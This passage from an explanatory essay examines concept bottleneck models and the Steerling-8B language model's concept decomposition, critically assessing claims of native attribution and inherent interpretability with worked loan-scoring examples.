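A concept bottleneck tries to give raw inputs meaningful features. It first converts the input into scores for concepts that people recognise, then computes the output from those scores. Suppose a network reads an applicant's bank statements and gives "stable employment" a score of 0.8 and "heavy spending" a score of 0.5. The bank then calculates

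20 + 50 · 0.8 − 40 · 0.5 = 40

The native terms are +40 for stable employment and −20 for heavy spending.

In a strict bottleneck, the output depends only on the concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, note that this often lowers accuracy, because the chosen concepts may leave out information that the task needs. Hybrid designs add a side channel to carry that information. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as intrinsically interpretable, because changing a concept changes the output, but the concepts no longer fully explain the output.

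### The sum inside Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies a hybrid bottleneck to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, so it learned to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output layer, it rewrites its internal state h as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers known concepts. Guide Labs defined over 33,000 of these by labelling text automatically, and each has a vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever the two sums don't capture.

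The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word y is also a sum:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

where W_y is the output layer's vector for that word. If a concept for publishing has an activation of 0.5 and its vector's product with the vector for "journal" is 4, it adds 2 to the score of "journal". In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one score.

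The sum is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so the terms would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The same kind of sum could be written for any language model with a linear output layer. The equations also imply that editing a concept changes the score only if ε stays fixed, because recalculating ε after the edit would cancel the change.

Steerling-8B differs in its training. Guide Labs trained the known concepts to match the labels and randomly removed the residual during training so that the model would learn to rely on the concepts.

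Guide Labs offers three kinds of attribution for the model, and only one is native.

| Attribution to | How Steerling-8B produces it | Native? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Terms of the sum above | Yes |
| Words in the input | Integrated Gradients, with a mask placeholder as the baseline | No |
| Training data | Search for similar passages | No |

Madsen and colleagues say that the search for similar passages doesn't estimate which training data caused an output. The search also compares passages in another model's representation rather than Steerling-8B's own. That other model produced the stored vectors for some 11 billion passages, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's internal state into the same format.

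### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a given kind of attribution, if its training ensures five things:

- **Nativeness:** the variables that get credit are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts how much the output changes after an intervention, to within a stated tolerance.
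- **Validity:** training prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the attribution reports the rest.

They don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

The concept terms satisfy nativeness. They also satisfy agreement exactly, as long as the intervention changes a concept's activation in the final sum and leaves the residual unchanged. Guide Labs instead steers the model by adding a concept's vector to earlier layers, and the sum can't be used to predict how the later layers will process it. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts they tested didn't activate, no matter how strongly they added the vector. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of validity, since the model had never encountered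 such additions. They then trained the model on these additions, and the average strength of the intended concept in the generated text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale of 0 to 2.

For input words, the mask is a better baseline than a vector of zeros, because the model was trained on a lot of partly masked text. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates blends of the mask's vector and the word's, which do not occur in training. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole path from mask to word as familiar from training.

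Attributions to input words can also disagree with the effect of masking them. Suppose a score is the product ab, where a and b correspond to two different words and each rises from 0 for a mask to 1 for the actual word. Integrated Gradients gives each word ½, but masking either one lowers the score by 1. Masking words one at a time and recording the change in score would avoid both problems. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution this way before they switch to Integrated Gradients.

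Interpretation is harder to verify. A language model rated how well each concept's description matched the words it promotes, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The average error in detecting known concepts is only 0.002, but if ten of the 33,000 concepts applied to each passage, a detector that always gave each concept's overall frequency would have an error of 0.003 or less.

Madsen and colleagues report a coverage of 87.6%, which is the share of the scores that concepts account for. This figure includes the unknown concepts, so the known concepts alone must account for less. The measure also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 10, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the score is 2. Half of that score comes from the residual, but the measured coverage is 95%.

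### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small versions of both diffusion models and ordinary language models with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. The measures of interpretability all improved with more computation.

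The trend probably overstates how much the performance penalty shrinks with scale. Every model used the same concept library, so the module was larger than everything else combined in the smallest models but makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this held back the smallest models and made the improvement with scale look steeper. The curve they fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

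Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. It beat two of them by two to three points and trailed the best by almost 16. The gap widened after instruction tuning, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4%.

The developer ran this evaluation itself and took the other models' scores from published reports. The models differ in their data and design as well as in computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers scores. The small models with and without the module provide a fairer comparison.

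### Concepts that carry something else

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's activation encodes information not covered by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The "sports" term would still correctly predict the effect of changing the activation, but its label would mislead people about the reason for that effect.

Suppose the network in the bank's bottleneck model learns to lower "stable employment" from 0.8 to 0.7 for applicants from a certain neighbourhood, because this helps to predict defaults. Those applicants lose five points, and the bank's letters to them give employment as the reason. No calculation using the native terms would reveal the mistake.

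Leakage arises because training rewards any activation that improves the final prediction. Guide Labs limited leakage by often replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones during training. It phased this out in the later stages because labels aren't available when people use the model.

Even without leakage, a concept term explains only the last step of the prediction. An applicant can't directly change a score of 0.5 for heavy spending. They need to know which payments led to it, and finding that out requires a post-hoc attribution through the network that computed the concept, with all the usual problems of post-hoc methods.

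### One output, several sums

The terms of a model with interactions aren't unique, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out. The earlier example 3a + 2b + 4ab can also be written as

7a + 2b + 4a(b − 1)

At a = b = 1, the first version has terms of 3, 2 and 4, and the second has terms of 7, 2 and 0. Each set of terms is native to a program that computes its output by adding them. A convention can single out one set of terms, for instance by requiring each interaction to average zero over either feature, but the terms then depend on which data are used to compute the average.

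When features are correlated, the data may not determine the terms, even without interactions. If tax-return and payslip income are always equal, then 0.5 · tax-return income gives everyone the same score as 1.5 · tax-return income − 1 · payslip income. For the refused applicant, who earns 40, the first formula has a single income term of +20, while the second has +60 for tax-return income and −40 for payslip income. Each set of terms is faithful to its own formula, but nothing in the data supports telling the applicant that payslip income lowered their score by 40 points.

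Steerling-8B has the same problem on a larger scale. It has far more concept vectors than its internal state has dimensions, so many combinations of activations add up to the same state. Its training discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts, but measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Some of the credit given to an unknown concept might equally well go to a known one.

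### Are attention weights native?

Whether attention weights count as native attributions is disputed. An attention layer in a language model computes, for each position in the text, a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The weights can look like measures of how important the words at those positions are. The argument for calling them native is that the network multiplies by these weights and changing one can change the output, which is the test that Gao and colleagues use.

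But the weight is only one factor in a word's contribution to a score. A word with a weight of 0.9 whose vector would add 0.1 to the score contributes 0.09, while a word with a weight of 0.1 whose vector would add 5 contributes 0.5. In later layers, the vector at a position also contains information from other words, so a large weight doesn't show which word the information came from. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the attention map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

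Attention weights alone don't qualify as a native attribution if its numbers have to be terms of the output. Backpack language models, which Gao and colleagues describe, come closer. They give every word several fixed "sense" vectors and add weighted copies of these vectors to produce the output. Each weight multiplied by its vector's effect on the score is a native term, although an ordinary network still computes the weights.

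### What the theorems imply for native terms

The theorem that no rule for reading SHAP values beats guessing also applies to native terms when the reader sees only the numbers for one input. This is because the counterexamples in its proof are additive models, whose terms match their SHAP values up to a constant.

However, someone with an additive model can publish its curves. The straight and the peaked model in the earlier example both give the input an attribution of 1, but a plot shows that one is rising there and the other is falling. A plot also shows whether a feature has any effect within a given range. A term for two features has to be plotted as a surface, and terms for three or more are impractical to plot. For Steerling-8B, the formula shows how a score responds to a concept's activation in the final sum, but not how it responds to changing a word in the prompt.

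The recourse theorem covers every attribution, including native ones. The model f = x² is additive, and its only term is x². This term is positive everywhere except at zero, so if it is read as advice, everyone not at zero should move right. With the same goal, reach and population as before, this advice fails everyone below −0.25, which is 40% of people, the same share as SHAP. Moving a constant between the term and the intercept changes who gets bad advice, but not how many people do. The full curve avoids the problem because it shows that f rises on both sides of zero, so people can choose which way to move.

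The intercept matters even in the linear loan model. If the bank subtracts the averages, the refused applicant's native terms are the same as the SHAP values, which didn't provide recourse within a reach of 10. Moving in the direction of the original terms, +20 for income and −20 for debt, does reach the pass mark within that limit, at an income of 46.7 and a debt of 13.3, which is 9.4 away.

Native terms are only as robust as the functions that compute them. Explainable Boosting Machines build their curves from trees, so the terms jump at each step. Steerling-8B uses only the top 32 known concepts, so when a concept drops to 33rd place, its term falls to zero, even if the model's internal state has barely changed.

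Retraining can change native terms as much as SHAP values. The bank's two models are both additive, but one uses tax-return income and the other uses payslip income. Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed concept library helps because explanations then use the same named concepts in every training run. However, the amount of credit a concept gets can still differ between runs. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data may lead to quite different models, but sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

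Additive models do make it cheaper to steady explanations by averaging. The average of 25 additive models is another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the original curves, so the lender has only one model to run. The bank could combine its two models into

score = 30 + 0.25 · tax-return income + 0.25 · payslip income − 1 · debt

and use that single formula both to make its decisions and to explain them.
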